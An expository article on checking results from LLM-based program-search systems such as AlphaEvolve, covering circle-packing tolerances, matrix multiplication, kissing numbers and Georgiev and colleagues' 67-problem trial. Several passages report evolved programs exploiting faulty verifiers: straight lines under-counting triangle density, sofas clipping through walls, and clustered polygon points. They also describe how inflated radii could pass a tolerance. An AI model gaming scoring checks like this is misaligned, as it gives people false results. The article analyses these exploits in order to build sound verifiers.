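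The squares are then larger than 10¹⁹, too big for the 64-bit integers in many numerical libraries. A check that used those integers could overflow, as the forces did in Feldt's aircraft simulations. Python's own integers have no size limit, so they avoid this problem.

Novikov and colleagues don't describe how they got from a numerical search to whole-number coordinates, but they write that the largest distance from the origin is smaller than the smallest distance between points. If the inequality is strict, any two points are more than 60° apart as seen from the origin and no two of the 593 outer spheres touch, so the arrangement has some slack.

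A search that only minimises overlap tends to stop at the edge of the valid region, where there is no slack. The search can avoid this by requiring a larger minimum distance than necessary. If it uses 2 + 10⁻⁸ instead of 2 and gets every remaining overlap below 10⁻¹⁰, the true distances are all greater than 2. Anyone can then enlarge the arrangement, round it and apply the lemma.

### Kissing records since 2025

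The record of 593 lasted less than a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* describes how agents on the EinsteinArena platform raised it to 594 and then to 604. Together AI, which built the platform, dates the arrangement of 604 spheres to 11 April 2026. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, from September 2026, also gives the sequence as 592, 593 and 604.

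Together AI also describes how the collaboration turned a numerical near-solution into exact coordinates. The agents used LSQR, a standard method for least-squares problems, to reduce the overlap from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰, then rounded coordinates such as 1.9999… to the nearest whole numbers. This kind of rounding doesn't need slack, because the coordinates were already approaching whole numbers. The tiny overlap made those numbers easier to recognise, but the proof has to come from the exact coordinates.

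Others have also published material for checking their records. Ho (2026), in *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions*, released all 11,948 points of his arrangement with verification scripts. Kamenetsky (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*, started from the 52,416,000 shortest vectors of a 48-dimensional lattice (a regular grid of points) and improved the bounds in all thirteen dimensions by between 232 and 159,220 points. He verified all the results in exact integer arithmetic and distributed the certificates with his code.

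*GigaEvo* (2025), an open-source program-search framework, adopted the whole-number formulation from AlphaEvolve and used it in dimension 12, where the record was then 840.

### Matrix multiplication with rounded coefficients

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. It also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so one can multiply two 4×4 matrices by dividing each into four 2×2 blocks, then using the method both to combine the blocks and to multiply each pair of blocks. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

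Methods of this kind all have the same form. Each step multiplies a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries of the second, and each entry of the result is a weighted sum of these products. Let uᵣ, vᵣ and wᵣ be the weights, or coefficients, that belong to step r. The method is correct for all matrices if

Σᵣ uᵣ(a) · vᵣ(b) · wᵣ(c) = T(a, b, c)

for every entry a of the first matrix, b of the second and c of the result. Here T(a, b, c) is 1 if the product of a and b is one of the terms of c, and 0 otherwise. T is a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, and the left-hand side is a decomposition of it. The number of terms in the decomposition equals the number of multiplications. For 4×4 matrices there are 16³ = 4,096 equations, and a method with 48 multiplications has 2,304 coefficients.

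A numerical search starts with random coefficients and adjusts them to make the total squared error in these equations small. One entry of a 2×2 product shows why a small error isn't enough. The top right entry should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, and Strassen's method computes it from two of its seven products:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

The two terms with a₁₁b₂₂ cancel. Suppose that a search returns 0.9998a₁₁ + 1.0001a₁₂ for the bracket before the last b₂₂. The result is

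a₁₁b₁₂ − 0.0002a₁₁b₂₂ + 1.0001a₁₂b₂₂.

The squared errors add up to only 5 × 10⁻⁸, but the formula is wrong for almost all matrices. If we round 0.9998 and 1.0001 to 1 and multiply out the brackets again, we get the correct entry exactly.

Novikov and colleagues put this rounding into the verifier. For each matrix size, it runs the evolved program from several random starting points and rounds every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer, so the search can't gain anything from a small numerical error. The score depends on the smallest number of multiplications the program achieves and on how many starting points lead to it. Checking the equations is easy after rounding, because half-integers have finite binary expansions and even double-precision arithmetic on them is exact as long as the numbers stay small.

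There is another reason to distrust a small error, which is that there may be no exact solution nearby. A simpler problem shows how this can happen. Suppose we want to write a²b as a weighted sum of two cubes. For any small ε,

((a + εb)³ − a³)/(3ε) = a²b + εab² + ε²b³/3.

The error approaches zero as ε shrinks, but no weighted sum of two cubes equals a²b exactly. Similarly, a tensor can have arbitrarily accurate approximate decompositions with fewer terms than any exact one. The coefficients in such approximations grow without limit as the error shrinks (here the weight is 1/(3ε)), and rounding them doesn't give a correct formula.

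AlphaEvolve started from a standard gradient-based program and changed it extensively. In the run that led to the 48-multiplication method, 15 successive edits added random noise, a penalty for large coefficients and a penalty for coefficients far from integers and half-integers. The prompt also included a request for nearly whole coefficients. Some edits changed the program's own error function, even adding noise to the tensor it was supposed to match. These changes were harmless because the verifier checked only the rounded coefficients, and the evolved code had no control over that check.

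Of the 54 matrix sizes in the paper, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method in 14, matched it in 38 and fell short in two. The most widely known improvement multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues describe it as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's 49 for a number system such as the rational, real or complex numbers. An earlier system had reached 47, but only in arithmetic with the two elements 0 and 1. The claim also excludes some older methods that need fewer than 49 multiplications, because they are not tensor decompositions and can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

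Because of the rounding, the verifier also rejects correct decompositions whose coefficients are thirds or square roots. For the product of a 4×4 and a 4×9 matrix, AlphaEvolve needed 108 multiplications, while the record was 104. Smirnov, who set that record in 2022, asked in his title whether the solution was "irreducibly irrational". If so, AlphaEvolve's verifier could not have accepted it. Novikov and colleagues don't explain the shortfall, and they also ran into memory limits with larger matrices, so the rounding rule is only one possible cause.

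### Which results had no exact certificate

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, which rules out problems that require experiments by hand. A language model can grade qualities that are difficult to score with code, such as simplicity, but the team had not optimised AlphaEvolve for this. They don't discuss programs that exploit a faulty evaluator.

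Some of AlphaEvolve's engineering applications had safeguards that would have limited the damage from a faulty program. Its rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. When AlphaEvolve rewrote code for language models, the system compared each version with the original on random inputs. Such tests can miss errors, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

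The mathematical results vary more. In one problem about sums and differences, the construction is a set of up to 54,265 integers. The verifier only has to count the different sums and differences, so rounding enters only through the logarithms in the final formula. For most of the other problems the paper gives decimal values without an exact certificate, and refers readers to a public notebook for the data and verification code. How much this matters depends on the problem, as four examples show:

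| Construction | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | What an exact check must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points in the plane: squared ratio of largest to smallest distance | 12.890 | 12.889266 | Only the ratio, since any set of distinct points is valid |
| 11 points in a triangle of area 1: smallest area of a triangle between them | 0.036 | 0.0365 | All points lie in the triangle, and none of the 165 areas is too small |
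| 12 unit hexagons in a larger hexagon: its side length | 4.0 | 3.942 | The hexagons lie inside and do not overlap |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem: upper bound from a step function | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | The heights lie between 0 and 1 and have the right total, and no overlap exceeds the bound |

The 16 points are the easiest to check, because anyone can compute the squared ratio exactly from the stored coordinates. The hexagons take more work because of their angles, but the gain of 0.058 is large enough that small corrections to the packing would not erase it.

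The minimum overlap problem leaves much less room for numerical error, since the gain is only about three millionths. The paper gives two values for the earlier record, 0.380926 in a figure and 0.380927 in the appendix. The difference may come from rounding, because an upper bound must be rounded up to remain true, but it is about a third of the gain.

Two other results are given as decimals. One is the bound of 0.3521 for an uncertainty principle in Fourier analysis. The other is the set of packings of unequal circles, where the gain for 26 circles in a square was about a thousandth.

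## Mid-2025 to 2026: circle packing in the open reimplementations, and what a tolerance is worth

AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 unequal circles became a standard test for open-source versions of the system. The task is to place 26 circles in a square of side 1 so that no two overlap, none crosses a wall, and the sum of the radii is as large as possible. If circle i has centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of circles i and j, a packing is valid when

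rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle, and

rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ dᵢⱼ for every pair.

That makes 104 wall conditions and 325 pair conditions.

The earlier record, on Erich Friedman's packing website, was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586276. *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) points out that the website gives only three decimals. The exact gain is therefore unknown, but it was more than 0.0008.

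Nobody has proved what the largest possible sum of the radii is, but area gives a rough upper bound. The circles cover at most the whole square, so π times the sum of the squared radii is at most 1. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when all the radii are equal, so it is at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. A reported score of 3 would therefore reveal a faulty verifier, but a hundred-thousandth added to every score would arouse no suspicion.

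### OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve

Sharma's *OpenEvolve*, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, shows how the evolved programs changed during a run on the 26-circle problem. The first program placed the circles in rings around the centre of the square. The program from generation 10 had a central circle of radius 0.1675 with six neighbours of radius 0.1035, and it left a gap of 0.0005 between them "for stability". By generation 100 the circles stood in staggered rows. The final program no longer relied on fixed coordinates and used SLSQP (sequential least squares programming), a standard numerical method, to adjust all the centres and radii together.

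SLSQP stops when the constraints hold to within a tolerance, and OpenEvolve's verifier accepts circles that overlap or extend past a wall by up to 10⁻⁶.

Sakana AI built ShinkaEvolve to reduce the number of programs that a search has to test. The system rejects new programs that closely resemble old ones and makes more use of the language models whose edits have raised the score (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025, *ShinkaEvolve*). It took 150 generations to find its best packing. The best program starts from a spiral of circles and alternates between SLSQP and simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse packing to escape a local optimum. Lange and colleagues used OpenEvolve's verifier for this run.

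ThetaEvolve, which Wang and colleagues built on OpenEvolve, uses a single small language model and can train it by reinforcement learning during the search, with the verifier's score as the reward. Its best circle packings came from a model with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues kept OpenEvolve's tolerance but noted that it slightly changes the optimization problem, so they call the version with the tolerance CirclePacking-T and treat packing with zero tolerance as the formal task. To meet the zero tolerance, they shrink the circles slightly after the search.

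| Run | Tolerance | Score from the verifier | Score of the valid packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 0 | 2.63586276 | 2.63586276 |
| OpenEvolve | 10⁻⁶ | target of about 2.635 | – |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run | 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ | 2.635983099 | 2.635982839 |
| ShinkaEvolve, second run | 0 | 2.635977709 | 2.635977709 |
| ThetaEvolve, best run | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6359857 | 2.63598308 |

Wang and colleagues use the last entry when they compare ThetaEvolve with other systems. It appears to be a score after shrinking, though not necessarily of the packing that scored 2.6359857.

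The published figures for ShinkaEvolve also conflict. Lange and colleagues give the tolerance in their main run as 10⁻⁶, while Wang and colleagues give it as 10⁻⁷. Wang and colleagues also print the score as 2.63598283 in one place and 2.635983283 in another. In a 2026 awards entry also titled *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin claim a score of 2.63598325 and do not mention a tolerance. All the scores for the main run lie within 5 × 10⁻⁷ of one another.

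The zero tolerance given for AlphaEvolve comes from Wang and colleagues' description of its verifier. Lange and colleagues call the same verifier "exact", but if it computes in double precision, it can still accept an overlap of about 10⁻¹⁶, which is far too small to affect any digit in the table.

An evolved program could also raise its score by changing the verifier, and the open systems include measures to prevent this. ShinkaEvolve, like AlphaEvolve, marks the editable part of the program, and it requests a new edit if a proposal changes anything else. In ThetaEvolve, the program saves its packing to a separate file, which is then read by a verifier that the language model can't edit. Neither measure stops a program from exploiting the tolerance, because a packing with an overlap of 10⁻⁷ still passes an intact verifier.

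### What a tolerance is worth

Suppose that a verifier with tolerance τ accepts a packing if each circle extends past a wall by at most τ and rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ dᵢⱼ + τ for every pair. Let S be the largest sum of radii in a valid packing of n circles, and S(τ) the largest sum that the verifier accepts. S(τ) is at least S by the general argument about F and F(τ), and for circle packing we can also work out how much larger it is.

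Enlarging every radius in the best valid packing by τ/2 raises the score by nτ/2. The verifier still accepts the packing because the sum of the radii in each pair grows by only τ, and each circle extends past a wall by at most τ/2, both of which the verifier allows.

Now start with any accepted packing and shrink every radius by τ. This lowers the sum for each pair by 2τ, which is more than enough to remove an overlap of τ, and it also brings every circle back inside the walls. The result is a valid packing (provided no circle was smaller than τ to begin with), and its score is lower by nτ. Together, the two steps give

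nτ/2 ≤ S(τ) − S ≤ nτ.

For 26 circles and τ = 10⁻⁶, the tolerance raises the best score by between 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

We can also find the exact value. Shrink the radii of an accepted packing by only τ/2. The circles no longer overlap, but they may still extend past the walls by τ/2, so they form a valid packing of a square with side 1 + τ. The step also works in reverse, since any valid packing of the larger square becomes an accepted packing of the unit square if we enlarge its radii by τ/2. The best sum in the larger square is (1 + τ)S, because packings scale with the square. Therefore

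S(τ) = (1 + τ)S + nτ/2 = S + τ(S + n/2).

For 26 circles, S is about 2.636 and n/2 is 13, so the tolerance adds 15.6τ. This is 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ for τ = 10⁻⁶ and 1.56 × 10⁻⁶ for τ = 10⁻⁷. For two circles the formula gives 1.586τ, or 0.793τ per circle, which matches the calculation for two equal circles at the start. When n is large, n/2 is much larger than S, so doubling the number of circles roughly doubles the amount that the same tolerance adds.

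### Which differences are real

ShinkaEvolve's main run scored 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ more than AlphaEvolve. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could explain at most about an eighth of this.

Lange and colleagues found that their packing satisfies AlphaEvolve's verifier if they reduce every radius by 10⁻⁸. This lowers the sum of the radii by 26 × 10⁻⁸, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is the difference between the two scores for the main run in the table. Even after this reduction, their packing leads AlphaEvolve's by 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

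The repair also makes the disagreement about ShinkaEvolve's tolerance unimportant. Shrinking two circles by 10⁻⁸ each removes an overlap of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, so no two circles in the original packing can have overlapped by more than that. The packing would have passed with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷.

ThetaEvolve's lead over ShinkaEvolve is much less convincing. Wang and colleagues report a new best value of 2.63598308, compared with 2.63598283 for ShinkaEvolve, a difference of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The repair lowered ShinkaEvolve's score by almost exactly this amount, from 2.635983099, which is slightly higher than ThetaEvolve's. Wang and colleagues also write that the two packings look very similar, whereas AlphaEvolve's is symmetric and theirs is not. Most likely, both systems found the same arrangement, and Lange and colleagues shrank ShinkaEvolve's circles a little more than necessary. Wang and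 colleagues also give another figure for ShinkaEvolve, 2.635983283, which would put it ahead of ThetaEvolve.

Their claim about speed doesn't depend on these digits. ThetaEvolve's program finds its packing in about 3 seconds, while ShinkaEvolve's takes about 75.

The tolerance also affects a comparison within the ThetaEvolve paper. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the best run with reinforcement learning scored 2.6359857. The best without it scored 2.6359834, even though those runs were longer. The difference is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, much less than the 15.6 × 10⁻⁶ that the tolerance can add, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning found a better packing.

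The other evidence for reinforcement learning on this problem is stronger. The average over three runs was 2.6359840 with it and 2.6359541 without it, a difference of about twice what the tolerance can add to a score. For a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best score was 2.5225 with it and 2.2491 without it, a gap too large for a tolerance of this size to produce.

None of these runs used the tolerance fully. If ThetaEvolve's valid score of 2.63598308 is close to the best possible for its arrangement, the tolerance would allow a score of about 2.6359987. The highest reported score, 2.6359857, is only about a sixth of the way from the first figure to the second. This is probably because these programs give an optimiser such as SLSQP the true constraints, so the violations come from the optimiser's small errors. A program that added 5 × 10⁻⁷ to every radius of a valid packing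 just before returning it would raise the score by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than five times the difference between the best scores with and without reinforcement learning.

### The case for a tolerant search

Lange and colleagues argue for relaxing the task during the search and correcting the result afterwards. They also ran ShinkaEvolve with AlphaEvolve's zero-tolerance verifier. This run needed to test more programs and ended at 2.635977709, about 5 × 10⁻⁶ below the repaired packing from the main run. Both packings are valid, so the tolerance did not inflate the difference, and the tolerant search led to a slightly better packing.

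This benefit is plausible, because a zero tolerance can make the score drop abruptly. ThetaEvolve gives a score of −0.1 to a program whose packing fails the validity check. With zero tolerance, an overlap in the sixteenth decimal place would lower an excellent packing's score by about 2.736, and the search would discard a program that needed only a trivial correction. A small tolerance keeps the program so that the search can improve it.

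The evidence from ShinkaEvolve is limited, however, because Lange and colleagues compare one main run with one strict run, and a search that depends on random choices will not end at the same packing each time. The strict run's packing was also very good. If it has the same arrangement as the main run's, its radii are smaller by only 2 × 10⁻⁷ on average.

It is also possible to avoid the abrupt drop without a tolerance by putting the repair inside the verifier. Let o be the largest overlap between two circles, and w the furthest that any circle extends past a wall. If the packing is invalid, the verifier can shrink every radius by

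δ = max(o/2, w)

and score the packing as the sum of the original radii minus nδ. A packing with an overlap of 10⁻¹⁶ then loses almost nothing. Exaggerating the radii doesn't help either. If a program adds ε to every radius of an invalid packing, then o grows by 2ε and w by ε, so δ grows by ε and the score stays the same. To cover rounding errors in the calculation, the verifier can shrink the circles by slightly more than δ.

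Shrinking all the circles equally can waste space, because most of them may not be part of the worst overlap. The verifier could instead keep only the centres and compute the best radii for them. With the centres fixed, the distances dᵢⱼ are constants, so all the constraints are linear in the radii. Maximising the sum of the radii is then a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Bérczi's method computes a common radius from the centres, and this extends it to circles of different sizes.

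### When shrinking is not enough

The repair works because reducing the radii loosens every constraint at once. We also know in advance how much the score will fall. Other problems may have nothing that can be adjusted this way.

If the two equal circles in the unit square must have a radius of exactly 0.292894, they do not fit, because the largest possible radius is about 0.2928932. But a verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ wrongly accepts them, because it allows radii up to about 0.2928940. Shrinking the circles would make the packing valid, but they would no longer have the required radius. Kissing configurations raise the same problem, because the outer spheres must stay the same size as the central one.

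Shrinking also does not help with a specification error such as the misplaced absolute value in Problem 6.4, because the score there does not depend on the function's scale.

Even when two packings are easy to repair, their ranking can be wrong if one system reports scores before the repair and another reports them afterwards. This matters particularly when any improvement counts, however small. The 2026 paper *EvoDuet*, for instance, defines a discovery as any solution that scores better than the previous best, with no minimum margin. If someone applied this rule to the 26 circles, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for the new packing and an exact score for the old one, a copy of the old packing with slightly larger circles would count as a discovery.

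### Global-optimization solvers

OpenEvolve's final program used a numerical optimiser, which raises the question of whether the language model was necessary. Berthold and colleagues tested this on three of AlphaEvolve's problems with SCIP, an open-source solver, and FICO Xpress, a commercial one. They specified the constraints and the quantity to optimise for each problem, then used the solvers to search for solutions.

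A global solver divides the possible values of the variables into regions and computes, for each region, a limit that no solution there can exceed. If the limit is worse than the best solution found so far, the solver can discard the region. If it can discard every region, it has proved that the solution is optimal, up to its numerical tolerance. For the larger packing problems the solvers didn't get this far, so their results are constructions in the same sense as AlphaEvolve's. Where they found better ones, the improvements were:

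| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 circles in a unit square: sum of radii | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |
| 16 points in the plane: squared distance ratio | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |
| 12 unit hexagons in a larger hexagon: its side length | 3.94192 | 3.94165 |

Berthold and colleagues checked all the solutions with AlphaEvolve's published verification code. They also rounded in the safe direction, down for sums of radii and up for distance ratios and side lengths.

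Solvers have tolerances too. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues write in a follow-up paper, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, that solvers for such problems typically allow a relative error of 10⁻⁶ in the constraints. For the 32 circles, an absolute tolerance of this size would add 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to the sum of the radii by the formula above. The gain over AlphaEvolve is 1.6 × 10⁻³, more than 80 times as large.

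The margin is smaller for the 16 points. In one of the solvers' models, every squared distance must lie between 1 and a variable t, which the solver minimizes. If each constraint could fail by 10⁻⁶, the true ratio of the largest to the smallest squared distance might exceed t by about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, roughly half the gain over AlphaEvolve. But anyone can compute the ratio directly from the coordinates, without relying on t.

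For packings, the solver's errors do have to be corrected. Berthold and colleagues describe a two-stage repair in the follow-up paper. First, they set the solver's tolerance to ε = 10⁻⁸ and made the constraints slightly stricter than the problem requires, multiplying the radii by 1 + ε in the conditions for pairs and by 1 + 2ε in the conditions for walls. A pair condition contains two radii and a wall condition only one, so these factors leave the same gap in both places when the circles are equal. For circles of radius 0.1, the gap is 2 × 10⁻⁹. This may be smaller than the solver's error, so the stricter constraints alone don't guarantee a valid packing.

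In the second stage, they processed every solution with arbitrary-precision arithmetic, which can keep as many digits as needed. For circles, the program keeps the centres fixed and changes all the radii by the same amount, choosing the largest value that satisfies every constraint. It then goes through the circles from smallest to largest, enlarging each one until it meets its tightest remaining constraint. This recovers some of the space left unused by the equal change. A margin of 10⁻¹⁵ protects the result from rounding in a double-precision verifier. Even if each of 32 radii were reduced by this much, their sum would fall by only 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

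Hexagons need a different repair because their size is fixed. The program keeps their angles and multiplies the coordinates of their centres by a common factor, just large enough that no two hexagons overlap. It then calculates how large the outer hexagon has to be to contain them. If the factor is 1 + 10⁻⁸, the side of the outer hexagon for the 12-hexagon packing grows by less than 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is much smaller than the gain of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ over AlphaEvolve.

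For the circles, Berthold and colleagues also tested whether they had correctly identified the structure of the packings. They imposed the apparent symmetry, required nearly touching objects to touch, and solved the problem again, obtaining the same solution every time. This can't prove that a packing is optimal, but it is good evidence that the apparent contacts are real and not solver errors.

### The Packomania records

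Eckard Specht has maintained Packomania, a database of the best known circle packings, since 1998. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, used its records for unequal circles in a square as targets for Discovery Loop, a small program-search system. In each iteration, a language model receives the current best program, a table of results and a list of recent ideas, and writes a complete new program. The new program replaces the old one if it improves the total score over all the targets. Sander ran 15 iterations overnight on a home computer, and the language model cost $27.72.

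The verifier shares no code with the evolved programs. It checks the walls and overlaps with zero tolerance, computes the sum of the radii itself, and shrinks the circles slightly to remove numerical errors. Discovery Loop beat the records for ten circle counts between 101 and 114, by 2.4 to 5.4 per cent. According to Sander, Packomania accepted all ten.

A tolerance could not have produced gains this large. The smallest was 0.125, for 101 circles, where a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could add less than 0.00006. Most of the improvement came from the simple program that Sander supplied at the start, which had beaten all ten records before the language model rewrote it. The model's rewrites then raised the total over all the targets from 59.39 to 59.98. That gain of 0.59 is less than a quarter of the 2.59 by which the ten records rose in total.

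Some of the old records were also weak. The record sum of radii was 5.163845 for 101 circles but only 5.055187 for 102. Adding a tiny circle in a gap of the 101-circle packing would have beaten the record for 102. The old records for 103, 105 and 106 circles were also below the one for 101, so anyone could have beaten them by adding more tiny circles. The old 102-circle packing reached less than 89 per cent of the area bound √(n/π), while the best 26-circle packing reaches almost 92 per cent and Discovery Loop's ten new packings reach about 93 per cent.

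Sander's other two targets were 26 and 32 circles, which program-search systems had worked on much more. Discovery Loop matched the records or came within 10⁻⁶ of them, but didn't beat either. With OpenEvolve's tolerance, which adds 15.6 × 10⁻⁶ to the score for 26 circles and 18.9 × 10⁻⁶ for 32, it could have reported new records for both.

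## November 2025: the trial on 67 problems and the scoring rules that accepted impossible results

A mistake in the scoring rule can raise a score far more than a small tolerance can. Georgiev and colleagues encountered several such mistakes in their trial of AlphaEvolve, published on 3 November 2025. The trial had begun with the functions that exploited errors in numerical integration.

The team took 67 problems, some solved and some open, from the literature on analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Most ask for the best value of some quantity. When the candidates had infinitely many adjustable parts, as functions do, the team restricted the search to a finite family, such as step functions. Preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours. Besides search mode, the team used a "generalizer mode", in which the evolved program had to produce a construction for any size n.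 The verifier ran the program for many values of n and averaged the scores. The team hoped the language model would recognise a pattern in the small cases.

According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said an expert in the right field might have reached any one of the results in a few months, while the team reached comparable ones in a day or two.

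In their conclusions, Georgiev and colleagues attribute the "cheating phenomenon" to leaky verifiers that test positivity at separate points and to unreliable calls to cheap language models. They report individual cases but no rate per problem or per run. In *math discovery at scale*, a blog post of 5 November, Tao (2025) wrote that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the verification code. The paper mentions only a precaution against one of the exploits in his post, so counting the paper's cases wouldn't give a reliable rate either.

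### Triangles and straight lines

The clearest case is Problem 6.46, which asks for the smallest possible triangle density in large graphs at each edge density. Edge density is the fraction of pairs of vertices that are joined by an edge, and triangle density is the fraction of triples of vertices in which all three pairs are joined.

A graph can have an edge density of up to 1/2 without containing any triangles, for example when its vertices are split into two equal groups and edges run only between the groups. Three equal groups, with every possible edge between different groups, give an edge density of 2/3 and a triangle density of 6 × (1/3)³ = 2/9. For an edge density of 0.6, the lowest triangle density is about 0.1415, reached with two groups of about 43.9 per cent of the vertices each and a third with the remaining 12.3 per cent. Razborov proved that no large graph can go lower, and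 his theorem gives the exact minimum for every edge density.

Georgiev and colleagues wanted AlphaEvolve to find this whole curve. To make the task harder, they didn't reveal the problem and asked only for 100 lists of real numbers (50 later in the paper). The verifier turned each list into a graph, calculated its two densities and plotted them as a point. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and used the area below the lines as the score, where smaller was better. The area soon fell below the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a correct score.

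The graphs could all be valid, but the mistake was in the lines between them. The line from (1/2, 0) to (2/3, 2/9) has a height of about 0.1333 at edge density 0.6, so the verifier gave credit for a triangle density that no graph with that edge density has. The true curve has corners at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and it bulges above the straight line between each neighbouring pair. AlphaEvolve chose its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

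The paper doesn't give the areas, but they follow from Razborov's formula. The area under the true curve is about 0.2114. With a point at every corner, the area under the straight lines is about 0.2101, and no choice of valid graphs can make the faulty score lower than that. The loophole could therefore lower the score by at most 0.0013, or about 0.6 per cent, and more than two thirds of this comes from the stretch between 1/2 and 2/3. The team noticed the error because the optimum had already been proved. On an open problem, an area 0.6 per cent below the old record would have looked like an ordinary improvement.

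Exact arithmetic would not have caught the error. The densities at the corners are fractions, and so is the area under a straight line between two of them, so a verifier using rational arithmetic would have returned the same impossible score. Interval arithmetic would only have bounded the area under the same wrong lines. Straight lines between sampled values are correct for the autocorrelation of a step function, which is linear between grid shifts, but the triangle verifier used them without a theorem to justify it.

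The repair relies on two simple facts about graphs. Suppose the program has supplied a graph with edge density r and triangle density s.

- Deleting edges never creates a triangle, so a graph with any lower edge density can also have a triangle density of at most s. In the diagram, this is a horizontal line from the point to the left.
- Adding an edge creates at most one triangle for each of the other vertices. In a graph with n vertices, raising the edge density by δ takes about δn²/2 edges, which create at most about δn³/2 triangles. There are about n³/6 triples, so the triangle density rises by at most 3δ. This is a line of slope 3 from the point to the right.

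At each edge density, the verifier takes the lowest of these lines. Some graph with that edge density has a triangle density no higher than this line, so the line can't be below the true minimum. The area under the lowest lines is therefore never smaller than the true area, wherever the program puts its points.

The new rule overestimates the curve between the graphs the program supplies. If the program supplies only the graphs at 1/2 and 2/3, the height at 0.6 is 2/9, or about 0.222, although the true minimum is 0.1415. To lower it, the program has to supply a graph with an edge density close to 0.6. With 100 of the best graphs, spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, the total area would be too large by less than 0.001. Under this rule, AlphaEvolve's points converged to the correct curve. The limit on the slope serves the same purpose here as in a rigorous grid check that a function is positive.

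### The moving sofa

A verifier can also leave gaps between the moments it checks. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get around the corner of an L-shaped corridor of width 1. Gerver found a shape with an area of about 2.2195, and Baek recently proved it optimal. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve propose a path as a sequence of shifts and rotations. The verifier started with a sofa that filled the corridor and removed every part that left the corridor along the path.

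If such a verifier tests only the positions listed in the path, the sofa may pass through a wall between two of those positions. For example, a rectangle of width 1 and length 100 fits into one arm of the corridor before the turn and into the other arm after it, so a verifier that tested only those two positions would accept an area of 100. Tao calls this "clipping", a term from computer graphics for objects that pass through each other. To prevent it, the team's scoring function counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor at all times.

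One can prove this by bounding how far any point of the sofa moves between two tests. A rotation by an angle θ (in radians) combined with a shift by v moves a point at distance r from the centre of rotation by at most rθ + v. A point that starts a step further than this from every wall can't reach a wall during the step. Small steps keep this margin small, so the verifier discards little of the sofa.

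The team took particular care with a three-dimensional version, in which the corridor turns first in one plane and then in another. They represented the sofa as a cloud of points, smoothed the path into very small steps and counted only the cells that stayed inside the corridor the whole way. Standard software for intersecting solid shapes was too slow, and its errors became hard to control after thousands of intersections.

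AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 per cent of Gerver's area, and within 1.5 per cent of the best known shape for a sofa that must turn both left and right. Its three-dimensional sofa has a volume of at least 1.81 by a rigorous count, which is larger than the estimated 1.7699 for the better of the two earlier candidates. The team estimates the new sofa's true volume at 1.84.

The same caution let the team give the evolved programs more freedom. In some problems about functions, the verifier has to replace an integral with a finite sum. Tao reports that AlphaEvolve could choose how finely to divide the line for this sum, provided that the score accounted for the largest error the choice could cause, so that a coarse division would lower the score.

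### Eight points in two places

Problem 6.53 is Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distance. According to Tao, the first verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in almost the same place.

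An example with eight points shows why this works. Four are very close together at one end of a long, thin polygon, and the other four are just as close together at the other end. Each vertex is then almost the same distance from all four vertices at the opposite end. If the groups are 1 apart and the points in each are 10⁻⁶ apart, on a very slight outward curve, those four distances differ by only a few parts in 10¹². A checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ would accept this as a counterexample. A smaller tolerance wouldn't help for long, because the program can move the points closer together.

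The repaired verifier first scales the polygon so that its largest distance is 1. For each vertex, it finds the four most similar distances and measures how unequal they are relative to their mean. It then divides this error by the square of the shortest side. In the example with eight points, shrinking the spacing within each group by a factor of 10 shrinks the differences between the distances by a factor of about 100. Dividing by the square cancels this advantage, whereas dividing by the shortest side itself would still reward smaller groups.

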